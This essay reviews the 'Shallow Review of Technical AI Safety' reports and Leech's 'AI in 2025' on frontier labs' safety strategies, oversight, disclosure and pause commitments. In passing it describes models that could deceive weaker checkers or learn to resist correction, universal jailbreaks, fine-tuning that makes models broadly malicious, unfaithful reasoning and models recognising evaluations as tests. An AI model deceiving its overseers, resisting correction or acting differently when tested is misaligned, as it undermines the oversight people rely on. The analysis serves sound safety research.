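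Even an accurate count of papers doesn't show whether more work would help. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists 57 papers on deliberate attacks on models and 3 on testing whether an AI can copy itself. Self-replication is a narrow question, and a few good tests might be enough for now, whereas each new model gives attackers something else to try.

Social-instinct AGI is harder to judge. Byrnes was the only person counted as working on it in both 2023 and 2024, and the 2025 estimate is still at most 5. A second full-time researcher might help a great deal if the approach is sound. But the plan depends on understanding brain circuits that nobody yet understands well, and perhaps few people could do the work.

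## Opinions on the frontier labs and the field's default strategy

Headcounts are a poor guide to an agenda's quality, and in most entries the authors say no more about quality than that. They have shared their opinions much more freely about the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Most of these opinions are in the editorials, and they changed a good deal between 2023 and 2025.

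### The bet on scalable oversight

In 2023 Leech and Lynn didn't distinguish between "massive labs, individual researchers, and sparsely connected networks", so OpenAI's Superalignment programme got the same kind of entry as one person on a small grant. In the editorial, though, Leech wrote that the labs "seem to be betting the farm on scalable oversight", which "relies on no huge capabilities spikes and no irreversible misgeneralisation".

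*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes a version of scalable oversight that works in rounds. A person usually does a task better with help from many copies of a trusted, moderately capable model. Developers train a stronger model to imitate the person and the copies working together, and copies of the stronger model can then help in the next round.

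Leech doesn't explain his two conditions, but it's fairly clear why this kind of oversight needs them. Each trusted generation of models checks one that is slightly stronger. If a training run suddenly produced a model far more capable than its checkers, they would probably miss its mistakes and any deliberate deception. The next round would build on a model that nobody had properly checked.

A model misgeneralises when it learns something that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. A model rewarded for satisfying judges might learn to be truthful or to be convincing, and the judges can't tell which as long as both lead to the same answers. Developers can tolerate such errors if they notice them and retrain, but not if the first visible failure does permanent harm or the model has by then learned to resist correction. This is presumably why Leech wrote "irreversible".

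The evidence that the labs were relying entirely on scalable oversight was thin. The 2023 review had entries on DeepMind's scalable oversight work, Anthropic's work with New York University, and OpenAI's Superalignment. But it also placed many of the estimated 80 mechanistic interpretability researchers at the same three labs, so they don't appear to have relied on oversight alone.

Leech next predicted in the editorial what the whole field would do, ending with "Who knows." He wrote that "We will throw together a dozen things which work in sub-AGIs and hope". His list included training on human feedback, intervening on models' internal signals, narrowing what each model can do, isolating models, curating their data, and "dubiously scalable oversight". He also expected a safety culture to slow things down, though he thought people could game it.

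The prediction does not fit well with the remark about the farm, since oversight is only one item on the list. Leech could reply that he was describing the labs in one case and an uncoordinated field in the other. In 2025 he kept the mixture and dropped the single bet.

### OpenAI's renamed teams

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* is mostly factual about OpenAI, but the facts it includes are gloomy. It prints old team names next to new ones, with "Superalignment" beside "Safety Systems" and "AGI Readiness" beside "Mission Alignment". It notes that Safety Systems had just lost its vice-president, Lilian Weng, that Alignment Science had lost its head, John Schulman, and that the reviewers had heard little about the Preparedness team since its leader left. Its graveyard lists 14 names under the heading "Old-school OpenAI", and no other frontier lab has such a list.

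There is also a joke that the responsibilities of the board's safety committee include acting with "an OODA loop 3 months long". An OODA loop is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so the joke is that the committee is slow.

The listed departures may have been a greater loss to OpenAI than to the field. The list includes Jan Leike, who had helped lead Superalignment, but a year later Arb Research listed him as the head of a scalable alignment team at Anthropic.

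A reader objected that OpenAI's Superalignment team itself was gone, not just its name. An author first replied that the people continuing the agenda were different but overlapped meaningfully with the old team. The reader responded that press reports had described the team as fully dissolved, that its central people had left, and that Leike had claimed OpenAI was missing its public compute commitments even before that. The reader also had not seen new work from OpenAI towards the team's stated goal, an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level.

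The author called this "very fair" but saw relevant work continuing in OpenAI's Alignment Science team and elsewhere in the field. The reader accepted that the agenda was still active.

The author's answer makes sense for a review organised by agenda, but a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI keeps its promises needs the commenter's version. The 2023 entry listed about $100 million of compute among Superalignment's resources, a figure based on a fifth of OpenAI's secured compute. If Leike was right, the review had counted compute that was only promised. The 2025 edition comes closer to the commenter's view by including "No named successor to Superalignment" in OpenAI's entry.

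### The labs get their own section

In 2025 the review moved the labs to their own section at the top. Arb Research lists each large Western lab's legal structure, safety teams, critics and investors. It also looks for a risk framework, which sets out how the lab will test for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will then apply, and an alignment agenda, which explains how the lab expects to get a model to behave as intended.

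| Lab | Public alignment agenda | Risk framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "None", plus a link to Boaz Barak's personal views | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Anthropic | "directions, bumpers, checklist, an old vague view" | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Meta | "None" | "FAF" |
| xAI | No such line | Risk Management Framework |

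The "None" for OpenAI means that Arb Research found no public plan. OpenAI does do alignment research, and the same entry lists 13 outputs, including work on training models not to scheme. Arb Research also warns that OpenAI is hard to treat as a single agent, and quotes Sam Altman, its chief executive, as saying that he rarely gets to have anybody work on anything.

Even so, "None" may be too strict for OpenAI. The company had already published core safety principles, including the view that steady growth in models' usefulness is an advantage. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* thought these principles amounted to "embracing an AI control agenda" for OpenAI's later plans. Principles are less than a plan, but Arb Research gave Anthropic credit for "an old vague view", so its standard can't have been very high. The entry is also a year old and needs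 checking before it is cited for OpenAI's current position.

The harshest sentence in the section is about China's AI companies. In one online copy of the review, Arb Research states that they "don't attempt to be safe" and often lack even ordinary safeguards. In another copy, the wording is "often don't attempt to be safe". The difference is important because a single company that tries is enough to refute the version without "often".

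Some companies do seem to try, at least where the law requires it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its reviewers commended several safety practices that Chinese regulation requires, though no Chinese company made the top three. The rules cover content labelling and incident reporting, which would do little about a misaligned model.

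The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (US), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe), with Mistral last. Yet the 2025 review's note on Mistral covers only how strong its models are, not safety.

In *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial that became a separate essay, Leech explains why he wanted to be hard on the Chinese labs. He found it "off" that people don't criticise these labs even when they are more negligent than Meta. Among the reasons he gives for this are that the labs aren't really at the frontier and that criticism would probably have little effect on them. He still thought it was "too much politics in what should be science". The complaint is fair, but it calls for judging each company separately, as the review does for the American ones.

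### A combination of methods that outsiders can't test

The main argument of *AI in 2025* is about iterative alignment, which Leech calls the world's de facto strategy and describes as "a stack of admittedly weak alignment and control techniques". He credits Anthropic with at least admitting that this is part of its plan.

For the weakness of each technique, he points to "universal" attacks that work about 90% of the time and break every model. He thinks that models themselves are not getting much more robust, and that the practical improvements come from auxiliary models that screen what goes in and out. He also cites the discovery that a few thousand steps of training on seemingly harmless material can make a model broadly malicious. (He counts this as good news on balance, since it suggests that models link bad behaviours together and that developers could push the whole cluster the other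 way.)

Weak methods can combine into a strong defence if they fail in different cases. Suppose three safeguards each let through one harmful request in ten. If their failures are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If they all fail on the same requests, one in ten still gets through. The strength of the defence therefore depends on how correlated the failures are, and Leech complains that nobody outside the labs can estimate this. "We don't know; they won't tell us," he writes of what is in the labs' stack of methods. People who attack models to find weaknesses can't see which layer stopped a failed attempt, and outside researchers mostly test methods one at a time.

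"They won't tell us" is somewhat exaggerated, as the essay's own examples show. OpenAI disclosed that in some recent launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute, and that it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them later. Anthropic released some details of how it watches for sabotaged evaluations. The document that accompanies a new OpenAI model grew from about 1,000 words for GPT-3 to 20,000 for GPT-5. Leech replies that such documents are still ad hoc and don't always report results for the version the company releases.

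The labs also have a decent reason for some of the secrecy. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing safety methods can show adversaries what they need to overcome. This is a better reason to withhold details from the public than from trusted testers. Leech reports that the time for testing before release had sometimes fallen to a week, and that none of four well-known outside evaluators seemed to have tested Gemini 2.5 before its release.

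Leech's bluntest remark is about the labs' written safety plans: "The race to the bottom is now a formal branch of the plan." According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), Anthropic's normal rule is that it should delay deployment if it can't put the required safeguards in place right away. Leech quotes the writer Algon, who noticed a footnote in Anthropic's plan about changing course if a competitor seems close to creating a highly risky AI. OpenAI and DeepMind later added their own versions, and DeepMind also made some parts of its plan conditional on other labs doing the same.

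The case for these clauses is serious. If a careful lab stops while a careless one carries on, the dangerous system may arrive anyway, and the careful lab will have less influence over it. But each lab decides for itself whether a rival is close, and has commercial reasons to decide that one is. When three labs have the same exemption, any lab that relaxes its safeguards gives the other two an excuse to do the same.

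Competition doesn't explain every change to the plans. Algon reports that Anthropic and DeepMind cut some safeguards because they had found the original requirements excessive, and that DeepMind raised its safeguards for machine learning research. Still, the labs have since moved in the direction that worried Leech. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

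### What the authors measured

The editorials conflate three claims about the labs: that they do much of the field's work, that they are all betting on the same strategy, and that they disclose too little. The editorials don't properly measure any of the three.

The claim that the labs do much of the alignment work is probably true, but it rests on rough headcounts, such as 500 or more people on iterative alignment. The "Shallow review" series never calculates the labs' share of the whole field. The 2023 and 2025 reviews only assert that there is a shared bet. On disclosure, Leech gives specific examples of missing information, but how much is "too little" is a matter of judgment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers made a similar judgment in December 2025, when they found that the labs' disclosures on risk still fell short and that the labs' external reviewers weren't truly independent.

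An outside count bears on the shared bet, and the 2024 review links to a count by the same group. Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the one category that fitted best:

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
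| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Five smaller categories | 11 |
| Safety with multiple AIs | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Scalable oversight falls under the category of enhancing human feedback, which also includes ordinary training on human ratings, so it was the main subject of at most 39% of the papers. It could be the largest area of the labs' research, but it is far from all of it.

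However, the number of papers is an imperfect measure of effort. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing interpretability research poses relatively few problems, whereas a company may want to keep a safety method secret if it also improves the product. Methods that make better use of human feedback often improve the product, so the paper count may understate how much the labs were investing in them.

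The count can't settle Leech's 2025 version of the claim either, which was about what the labs rely on when they release a model. A lab can publish 19 interpretability papers without relying on interpretability. The count also leaves out everyone else, so it doesn't show the labs' share of the field.

It is also dated. Delaney and colleagues found no lab papers on controlling untrusted AIs, but by the end of 2025 Arb Research listed a control team at Anthropic and control work at DeepMind.

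### Two verdicts on the models of 2025

Leech also judged how safe and useful the models of 2025 were. In *AI in 2025*, he asked whether reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were safer than older models. His first answer was that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 were "much more monitorable" because their written reasoning was longer and more faithful. He thought this lowered every kind of risk.

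He cites figures for how often a model's reasoning is a rationalisation after the fact. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Haiku 3.5, against 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned on. But ChatGPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had a rate of only 0.49%, so some of the gap may be due more to the models' size than to their age. None of the figures is for GPT-5 or Opus 4.5.

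Leech had doubts too. He noticed that reinforcement learning was making some written reasoning look strange, and that Sonnet 4.5 recognised 58% of evaluations as tests, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. A year earlier, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warned that the safety properties of language models "are not set in stone and might be lost", and gave partly faithful reasoning as an example.

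Leech argued in *AI in 2025* that AI had become much more impressive but "not proportionally more useful". A programmer replied in the comments that this "dramatically understates what progress feels like for programmers". The programmer said that getting code had meant writing it a year before, but now meant writing a prompt, running the result and repeating this a couple of times. They compared the change to going from assembly language to a modern programming language in one year.

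Leech agreed about coding, which he had already called an exception, and offered to add a footnote. He had meant the sentence for people who would otherwise read "useful" naively. He had some evidence about everyone else, including a St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI was saving about 1.4% of all work hours, though he called it "not strong" and noted that it used year-old data. Another comment in the thread suggests how both could be right: a tool becomes useful only once its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so steady progress can feel like a sudden jump in whichever field reaches that point first.
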